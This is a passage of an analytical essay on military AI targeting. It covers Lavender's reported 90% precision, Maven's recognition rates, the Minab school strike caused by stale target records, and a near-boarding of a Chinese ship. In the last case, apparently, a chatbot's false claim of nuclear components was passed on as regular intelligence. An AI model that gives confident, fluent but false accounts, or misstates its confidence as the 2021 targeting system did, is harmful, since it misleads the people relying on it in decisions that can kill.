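The magazine does not report what evidence the staff used to establish the truth about each person. They presumably read intelligence files, since they could hardly have questioned people in Gaza. If a fighter had given his phone to his brother, the file might show the brother's movements under the fighter's name, and a checker who relied on it would count the mistaken identification as correct. The 10% figure therefore includes only mistakes that the checkers could detect.

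The check also wasn't blind. Every name in the sample came from the software's own selections, so the checkers knew what answer it had given. Radiologists in Dratsch's study did badly in the same situation. A better test would have mixed in people with low scores and hidden all the scores. It would also have helped estimate how many fighters the software missed, which can't be done with a sample of only the people it selected.

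### Why one system can have several accuracy figures

The 90% is an estimate of precision, the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged. Calling it "accuracy" can confuse readers, because accuracy usually means the share of all cases, flagged or not, that a system classifies correctly. In an invented population of 1,000,000 people that includes 30,000 fighters, software that flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else would have an accuracy of about 99% but a precision of about 74%.

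| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fighter | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilian | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

If software screened a million people, 30,000 of them fighters, and it flagged 90% of the fighters and cleared 99% of the civilians, its list would have 36,700 names, about as many as Lavender's at its peak. Its accuracy would be 98.7%, only slightly better than the 97% it would score by flagging nobody. The list's precision, the share of people on it who are fighters, would be only 73.6%, because 9,700 of them would be civilians. An army could truthfully announce the accuracy, the share of fighters found or the share of civilians cleared, but a reviewer could not tell from any of these figures that more than a quarter of the names were wrong.

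The software could flag only about 0.3% of civilians, or 3,000 people, if it found 27,000 fighters and 90% of the names it flagged were right. Even a system with a false positive rate of 1% would need to cut that rate by more than two-thirds to match the precision reported for Lavender.

Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* mistakenly reports that Lavender had a 10% false positive rate. In a territory of 2.3 million people with perhaps 30,000 fighters, that rate would put 10% of civilians on the list, or about 227,000 people, six times the list's reported length of 37,000. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed in error and the false positive rate was about 0.16%.

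Precision also measures only whether the names on the list are correct. +972 Magazine reported that bombs sometimes hit a home when the intended target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. Such strikes would not change the software's precision. One officer, A., described a typical calculation of one Hamas member and ten civilians in a house. If everyone inside died, Hamas members would be about 9% of the dead with a perfectly precise list, and about 8% with a list that was 90% right. Removing every wrong name would have spared thousands of families, but most of the people killed in such strikes would still have been civilians.

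### How the figure goes out of date

An error rate estimated from a sample applies to the list that the staff sampled, not to names that commanders add later by lowering the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold in the invented population raises the share of fighters flagged from 90% to 95% and the share of civilians flagged from 1% to 3%. The list gains 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians, so about 93% of the new names are wrong, and precision falls from 73.6% to 49.5%. The size of the real trade-off depends on the software.

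Officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on some days, and its use also expanded. One source told +972 Magazine that in the first two weeks officers entered several thousand people into the programs that tracked suspects to their homes, including members of Hamas's special forces and anybody who had entered Israel on 7 October. A few weeks later they were entering everyone Lavender marked. It is therefore doubtful whether the 90% and 37,000 figures describe the same list, although people often multiply them.

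The 90% accuracy figure and the 37,000 names are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of the names were right, Lavender had found 33,300 fighters. The Guardian's highest pre-war estimate for Hamas's armed wing was 30,000, so Islamic Jihad would have needed at least 3,300 more, and Lavender would have had to find every member of both groups. This is possible, because the estimates are rough and Islamic Jihad did have its own fighters. But B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, which makes such a complete list surprising. It seems more likely that the list at its peak was less precise than the sample, or that the checkers counted people outside the armed wings as correct.

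The war also changed the data. One of the magazine's sources said that Palestinians change phones constantly in wartime, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife. Human Rights Watch (2024), discussing the tool that monitored evacuation, pointed out that power cuts and damage to the telephone network made phone location data less accurate. Any system that relies on knowing where a phone is, or who is carrying it, would have the same problem. To keep the 90% figure current, the army would have had to sample again after each change of threshold or definition, and at intervals as conditions got worse.

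### How many errors remain after human review

A 10% error rate in the software's list would matter less if reviewers caught most of the mistakes. Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of right ones that they mistakenly reject. Out of N nominations, N × e × (1 − c) wrong ones survive the review, and so do N × (1 − e) × (1 − r) right ones. Dividing the wrong survivors by all the survivors removes N:

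error share after review = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

The first column of results below uses the 10% reported for Lavender, and the second uses the invented population, where 26.4% of nominations are wrong.

| What reviewers do | Wrong after review, if 10% were wrong before | Wrong after review, if 26.4% were wrong before |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catch 5% of wrong names, reject no right ones | 9.5% | 25.4% |
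| Catch 50%, reject no right ones | 5.3% | 15.2% |
| Catch 50%, reject 20% of right ones | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Catch 50%, reject 50% of right ones | 10.0% | 26.4% |
| Catch 90%, reject no right ones | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The fourth row shows a reviewer who rejects half of the names at random. This makes the list shorter but no more precise, so the number of names an army rejects is poor evidence that its review works. Reviewers improve a list only if they reject a higher share of the wrong names than of the right ones. To reduce an error rate from 10% to 1% without rejecting any real fighters, they would have to catch about 91% of the wrong names, far more than most participants caught in the experiments on wrong machine advice.

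For a check of sex alone, *c* is the share of wrong names that belong to women. If most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones passed to other men, as B. said, *c* was below 50%. If *c* was 5%, the check would lower the error rate from 10% to 9.5%. On a list of 37,000, it would remove 185 of the 3,700 wrong names and leave 3,515. If the staff had taken their original sample after removing the women, all the wrong names in it would belong to men, and the check would catch none of them.

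Reviewers would also learn very little from a check like this. With one name in ten wrong and *c* at 5%, they would reject one name in 200. At 20 seconds a name, that is one rejection for every 67 minutes of checking, and an officer who looked at 60 names a day might go three days without finding a mistake. The officer could easily conclude that the software was almost never wrong.

The formula treats *e* and *c* as separate, but more accurate software may lower *c* along with *e* by making reviewers less careful. To know the error rate of its strikes, an army would have to measure *c* directly, for instance by slipping known mistakes into the reviewers' queue.

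### Maven's recognition figures

Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video, and it is easier to check what an object is than whether a person belongs to an armed group. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These are Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Other accounts of the Bloomberg report describe the task more narrowly, as identifying a tank, and say the rate fell below 30% in snow.

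The 60% appears to be the share of real objects that the software recognised, which makes it closer to sensitivity than to precision. Software that finds 60 of 100 tanks might also label five tractors as tanks, or five hundred, and the figure would be the same. The number of mislabelled tractors matters at least as much to someone reviewing a list of proposed targets.

Two reports from Maven's early days seem to contradict each other for this reason. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the software's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The figures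 come from different places, but both could be true of the same video. If 100 vehicles appear and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and shadows as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, and 56% of its detections are wrong.

The special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first because they found it useless. If most of its detections were wrong, disconnecting it was not really algorithm aversion. They later found it helpful at times. Kraus reports that during one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

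Software that is worse than people on average can still help them find more objects. If Maven and an analyst each examined all the imagery and made unrelated mistakes, together they would recognise about 94% of the objects, since both would miss only about 6% (40% of 16%). But if the analyst looked only where Maven had marked something, the pair would find at most 60%, and about 50% if the analyst confirmed 84% of the correct detections. In bad conditions, the maximum would be 30%. Snow probably causes trouble for both, so the 94% is optimistic, but the comparison shows that the software's omissions matter more once people stop looking for themselves.

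Recognition rates also depend heavily on where the software is used. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground. The models also had trouble recognizing Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Airwars also lists dense foliage, decoys and the changing desert of western Iraq as difficulties.

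An old figure can be too low or too high. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the American team supporting Ukraine in 2022 gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. She also says that algorithms tend to become less accurate with use. The 60% figure is now more than two years old, and the software behind it has very probably improved.

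Many of the newer figures for Maven measure speed and volume. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. Republic World writes that targeting information that once took 12 hours now arrives in under a minute. Neither figure measures what share of the targets were wrong.

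Recent evidence on automatic target recognition is mixed, and it comes from settings where recognition is harder than in satellite photographs. Manson said in March 2026 that the technology had not yet succeeded on the drones she had investigated, although Maven's algorithms had sometimes picked out a Chinese destroyer in tests. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

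Software can also report its own confidence, which a reviewer might mistake for an error rate. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. A reviewer who took the rating literally would have expected 10 mistakes in every 100 answers, when there were about 75. Lavender's scores from 1 to 100 need the same caution. A score of 90 can be read as a 90% chance of being a fighter only if someone has checked that nine in ten people with that score are fighters.

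### Why recognising an object does not make it a target

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the Americans watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were friends driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

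Maven's detection would count as correct in a recognition test, because there was a vehicle on the road. It would have been equally correct if the men inside had been Islamic State fighters coming to defend the compound. Determining whether they were fighters required knowing who they were and what they were doing, which a recognition score doesn't measure, whether it is 60%, 84% or even 100%. People had also overlooked the vehicle until Maven detected it, so nobody had been following it or could say where it had come from.

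How much recognising an object reveals about whether it is a military target depends on the object. In Ukraine, recognising a Russian tank came close to identifying a military target, because civilians don't drive tanks, though the tank might already have been a wreck. A truck, a building or a man carrying something long could be either military or civilian. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often analysts correctly distinguished military from civilian, which was the distinction that decided whether Barakat's friends were lawful targets.

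The Decoder reports that current US doctrine requires commanders to distinguish military from civilian objects but makes vetting optional. If a commander skips vetting, a correct label on an out-of-date file can go straight to the decision about whether to strike.

The military's names for detections can hide this step. When the 18th Airborne Corps passed Maven's findings to Ukraine, it called them "points of interest". According to Kraus, each often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location, and the corps sent 267 on its busiest day. The Americans chose the term to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia, and Manson told Bateman that they kept the information just short of the legal definition of a target. Ukrainian forces sometimes acted on a point within seconds, which left little time for any further checking. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the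 algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may have been reasonable if he was only confirming that each object was a tank, but the same habit would be dangerous with trucks.

Manson also reports an argument that the military can tolerate more recognition errors in a war at sea. If commercial ships have had time to leave an area, commanders could treat everything still in it as hostile, and the software would only need to detect that something was there. The argument is sound when nearly all the remaining vessels are enemy ones, because with such a high base rate even crude software will have high precision. But it assumes that civilians have gone, and if some fishing boats have stayed, the software will mark them too. Israeli officers made a similar assumption about how many people had left buildings in Gaza.

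## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and American records still listed it as a military site. Maven's recognition rate has little bearing on this case, because nobody needed software to find the building. The missiles hit the intended target, but the planners' information about who used it was years out of date.

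Staff had prepared the day's target list with the Maven Smart System, and officials have since said some staff relied on it too much. Others blame rushed commanders or neglected records. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System shows intelligence from many sources on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to Katrina Manson's book, as quoted by CSIS. Computer-vision software draws a yellow box around each possible target in satellite or drone footage. A user can then select a target, compare possible attacking forces by distance, fuel and time, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's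 chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems and move detections between them by hand.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which can summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary language. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Ranking can still matter, because forces may attack a target near the top of a list before anyone has rechecked it. It is unknown whether Claude had any part in choosing the Minab site. The Pentagon has since turned to other AI companies, after Anthropic refused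 to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

According to CSIS, the claim that 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. The claim concerned time-critical targeting, in which staff must attack a target before the chance passes. The Minab compound was a fixed site that the United States had known about for years. The main danger with such a site is an outdated record, and the comparison doesn't show how well 20 people would notice one.

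American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April, Klare reports, the White House had counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, but journalists documented the destruction of civilian buildings. At this volume, even an error rate of one in 1,000 would have meant 13 wrong targets by early April. The real rate is unknown because the public learns only of mistakes that somebody discovers.

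### The morning of 28 February

The Associated Press reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and the school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on the way. About ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

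Munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. AP could not verify the number.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, and later said that it might never be possible to know what happened. The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. ProPublica reported that the investigative group Bellingcat had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. Munitions experts told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore that Iran has no such missiles (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details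 airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

The number of dead is less certain. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and its government used the deaths in its propaganda. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an early figure of at least 175 from Iranian state media. Later figures come from state media, the local prosecutor and the conflict monitor Airwars. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown, and *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) gives one version of the state media count.

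| Who counted | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, in AP | 168 | no separate figure |
| Minab's general prosecutor, in DeCamp | 156 | 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars, in AP | 157 to 168 | 123 |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | more than 150 | at least 123 |

Some outlets seem to have taken 168 as the total death toll, and others as the number of children killed. Airwars' figure is probably the most reliable, because Airwars spent months establishing the names of 157 of the dead and its total nearly matches the prosecutor's. The prosecutor's list includes 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although many reports called it a girls' school.

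### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the naval base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. In December 2025 dozens of people appeared to be playing in the yard, according to *Culisele atacului american care a dus la moartea*, an account of CNN's reporting by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. A search of Iranian business listings also turned up the school.

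*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, says that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst recognised the building as a school and told one other person. Over the following years, people reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. These repeated omissions suggest that the military had no dependable way to correct the database when someone noticed a change.

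The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said it had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals, so a reviewer who checked a target against those lists could be consulting the same neglected database that contained the mistake.

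Updating target records takes a long time. When the United States feared a war with North Korea in 2017, analysts needed more than a year to update several thousand records there. Before the Iran war, they were again rushing through thousands of targets. According to Antena 3, they started with the "upper-tier" ones, mostly mobile targets and sites that seemed most dangerous to American forces. Fixed sites came later, and the analysts had not updated all of the records when the bombing began.

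American forces were supposed to hit these upper-tier targets first, but the first day's list also included the Minab site, which the military had given a low priority for checking. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was a high priority for Centcom. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for day one. Nobody has explained whether an officer or the software's ranking put it on the first day's list.

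It is unclear how the building was listed in the record. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one person told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Bloomberg's sources describe a Revolutionary Guard facility.

### The checks before the strike

Vetting should have caught a record as old as this one. The doctrine Bloomberg reviewed for its June report calls vetting an "optional process" that a commander may start once the target list is ready. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April, after the strike, so it may not match the rules in force in February. A former senior intelligence official said it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom vetted targets before this campaign. Nobody has disclosed whether it vetted this record or, if it did,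 what the reviewers looked at.

According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed something odd, they would commonly ask for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. The flaw in this arrangement is that people used the software best at spotting a new wall or entrance only after they became suspicious, and an old file gave them little reason to be.

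Civilian-harm staff might have provided a more independent check. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021. It eventually assigned around 200 people to it, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to ProPublica. The staff mapped where civilians lived and worked around possible targets. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut about 90% of the posts. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one, though the military refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign.

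None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Their review had become routine but was not compulsory. It is uncertain whether they would have found the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the centre, told AP that staff there already knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that the cuts stopped the work of updating it. Even a full team could therefore have missed the school if it had checked only that list. Mapping the neighbourhood from scratch would have been much more likely to identify it, since ProPublica reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013.

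Critics of the civilian-harm programme argued that the law and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders slow to adapt. That objection has some merit when a target is moving, but little for a building the military had kept on file for years.

### What officials have blamed

The first detailed accounts played down AI's role. In March, Albergotti wrote in Semafor that people were at fault, because analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to enter them in the database. He thought AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Lawfare argued that the problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it involved AI. Albergotti's sources included former military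 officials who described how targeting usually works, which does not establish what happened in this case.

CNN reported in July that the targeting system had warned that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was years old and needed checking, according to three people familiar with the decisions. Antena 3 adds that a senior officer had to approve such a target before it could go on the list. Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the three people told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, both MIDB and MARS indicated that the records needed updating.

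In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave Bloomberg a third explanation. They said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. The Los Angeles Times says it is not clear why the staff expected this. The officials said that target lists that used to take hours to prepare took several minutes with Maven. They also blamed the old intelligence, the rushed planning and the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

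Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand a tool differently from what its contract provides. Palantir has an obvious interest in this answer, as the officials do in spreading the blame, but the two accounts are compatible because software can work as its contract requires while its users expect more from it.

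Klare writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list". That phrase could easily mislead readers, because the database listed the site as military years before the war. Maven may have moved it up the list, but no account shows that AI first identified the school as a military site.

| Claim | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| The building was a school, and US records were out of date | Established by satellite images and officials' statements |
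| US missiles hit it | Established in substance, though Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the targeting database | Reported by Bloomberg, and broadly supported by an official who spoke to AP |
| Commanders set aside warnings about old records | Reported by CNN from three anonymous sources |
| Some staff expected Maven to catch stale data | Reported by Bloomberg from officials in the inquiry |
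| Maven itself was at fault | Disputed by Palantir |
| Who vetted the site, and what their screens displayed | Unknown |

### The unpublished inquiry

In March the Pentagon opened what the military calls a 15-6 investigation to find out how the mistake happened, not whether the United States had made it, NPR (2026) reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, appointed an Air Force general from outside his command, who submitted the findings in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

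On the same day, Cooper said that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). AP's analysis also places the school inside the base's outer wall, but behind its own fence. Cooper's description may help explain why planners wanted to attack the compound, but it does not explain why they treated a fenced-off school as part of it.

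The military also held back a second source of evidence. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, but that by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant images and intelligence. One source said Centcom had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, even though the information could have helped commanders still carrying out strikes. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay since April came from having to trace failures going back years.

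In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It does not appear to have been released since. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but this may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing.

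According to the Los Angeles Times, United Nations investigators reported in September that the United States had broken its duty to take every feasible step to confirm that it was attacking a military target. They also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. These legal conclusions do not depend on whether the failure to verify came from trust in Maven or from haste.

### Was it an omission error?

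If staff did not check the record because Maven gave no alert, they made an omission error. The September account fits this description well, and it comes from people who took part in the inquiry and presumably saw the interviews with the staff concerned.

In the cockpit experiments, Skitka's students relied on an aid that was designed to announce events and usually did so, but Centcom's staff may have relied on a check that Maven was never designed to make. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven lacked such a check in February, or had a much weaker one. If so, warning staff that the software sometimes makes mistakes would have done little good, because they needed to know that neither people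 nor software were checking how old the records were.

It is harder to show that the staff would have found the school without Maven. Earlier reviewers had years to correct the record and did not. It is also unclear from the September account how many people expected Maven to catch stale data, or whether any of them handled this target. If the people who handled it had no time or permission to look further, their trust in Maven would have made no difference.

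### Did commanders override a warning?

CNN reports that the system did give a warning, which seems to contradict an omission error. Both could be true if the senior officers who approved additions to the list saw the warnings but the staff who later worked on the list in Maven did not. Those staff could have taken a target's presence on the list to mean that someone had checked it. This is a guess, but the inquiry could easily test it by finding out which screens displayed the warnings.

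The commanders who overrode the warnings were rejecting the computer's output, so this was not automation bias. It was not clearly algorithm aversion either, because they may have believed that the records were old and decided to accept the risk, much as some Israeli officers accepted Lavender's mistakes.

The warnings may also have been too common to be informative. Suppose, as an illustration, that 600 of the first day's 1,000 targets carried one and that only one of those 600 was a school. A commander could easily treat such a message as routine, particularly as it gave the age of the record but apparently not the reason for concern. The analyst's note about changes at the site would have been a much better warning, but it was in the other system.

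Even so, the commanders had a better option than ignoring the messages. They could have left unchecked buildings off the first list, although the North Korean effort shows that they could not have updated thousands of records in a few days. Waiting would have had a real military drawback, because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and boats and crews can leave a naval base. But the United States chose when to start the war, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. If CNN's sources are right, the decision to ignore the messages was a more direct cause of the strike than anybody's trust in Maven.

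### Would it have happened without AI?

The label could have been wrong without AI. People failed to correct it over several years, and American forces have made similar mistakes before. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. According to ProPublica, military investigators found that the crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban target because of several human and systems errors.

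Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI would have been more likely to prevent the Minab strike than to cause it. He is right that software could have found the school, since satellite images and the internet contained the evidence. But Maven already combined more than 150 kinds of data, and it apparently raised no alarm that stopped the strike. Software can prevent such a mistake only if someone has set it to look for that mistake and someone else acts on the result.

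Maven also affected how soon a commander acted on the old label. By CSIS's tenfold estimate, American forces would have hit only about 100 targets on the first day without Maven. The Minab site might still have been among them, because Centcom wanted to strike the Guard's naval forces early. Otherwise, the attack would have come on a later day, after Iran had closed its schools, and the missiles would probably have hit an empty building even if nobody had corrected the record.

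## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship

The false information in Minab was years older than the software. In another American mistake from the war with Iran, a chatbot produced false information that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on anonymous sources.

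### From a cargo list to a boarding party

In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was working on intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked a chatbot about the intelligence. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified material on board as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

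Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* describes how officials across the military treated the report as regular intelligence. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN article in which four people said the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two people said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

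One source said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, but boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been dangerous. The claim also fitted American officers' existing worries, because the United States was fighting Iran partly over nuclear weapons.

### What CNN could not establish

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. If the manifest listed a metal part with both industrial and nuclear uses, the chatbot drew a bad conclusion from a real fact, and correcting it might have taken a specialist. But if the ship was carrying furniture, anyone who read the manifest could have seen the mistake. The source who called the report "entirely false" did not make clear which case was closer to the truth.

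CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Accounts of its article differ on how the chatbot got the signals intelligence. Ynetnews writes that the system combined open sources with signals intelligence from government databases, which a public chatbot could not normally access. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed in the signals intelligence, which is possible with any chatbot, though doing so with a public one would be a serious security breach. Whether the chatbot was commercial or government may matter less for accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

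The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* attributes the story to the Department of War, but no other account mentions an official confirmation.

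The same article quotes Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, who said the chatbot was not designed for targeting and the analyst probably shouldn't have used it this way. That is fair, but the Pentagon has been encouraging its staff to use general-purpose AI. Its January 2026 strategy aims to give three million people access to AI models at every classification level. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's official platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts.

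With that much use, even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. Suppose staff entered 20 million prompts, 1% of them about intelligence, and 1% of the answers to those were seriously wrong. That would be 2,000 serious errors, and if staff caught 99% of them, they would still miss 20. The real numbers are unknown, but one of CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened elsewhere in the intelligence community.

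### Why a written report is harder to question than a score

Lavender's scores came with an estimate, however doubtful, of how many names were right, but the officers who received the ship report had no such estimate. A chatbot runs on a large language model, software that writes an answer piece by piece, estimating what text is likely to come next. A wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one, and usually nothing indicates how likely it is to be wrong. A user can ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the reply needs testing too, like the confidence ratings of the Air Force's experimental targeting system.

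The company that makes a model may not know its error rate on a military task either. Anthropic's model Claude is part of Maven, and in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, an Anthropic official says the company's chief worry was that it had not confirmed Claude could reliably compile target lists.

The standard format then hid where the claim came from, since the report looked like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that AI-written text "washes away signals about who the author is". An officer might know that an analyst exaggerates, or notice an awkward sentence where the writer was unsure. A language model can write a weak conclusion in the same tidy prose as a strong one, so the officer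 can lose both clues.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That description probably fits the analyst, who seems to have made a commission error by accepting the chatbot's answer without checking it properly. It fits the officers less well, because they did not know a machine was involved. They thought they were relying on a colleague, as the Vincennes officers were when they passed on reports that the airliner was descending. Training them to be more sceptical of AI would have helped little unless someone had told them AI had helped write the report.

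Each step also made the claim look better supported than it was. An officer who hears about the operation when aircraft are already in the air may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the intelligence. But if everyone is acting on the same report, the size of the operation is no evidence that the report is right.

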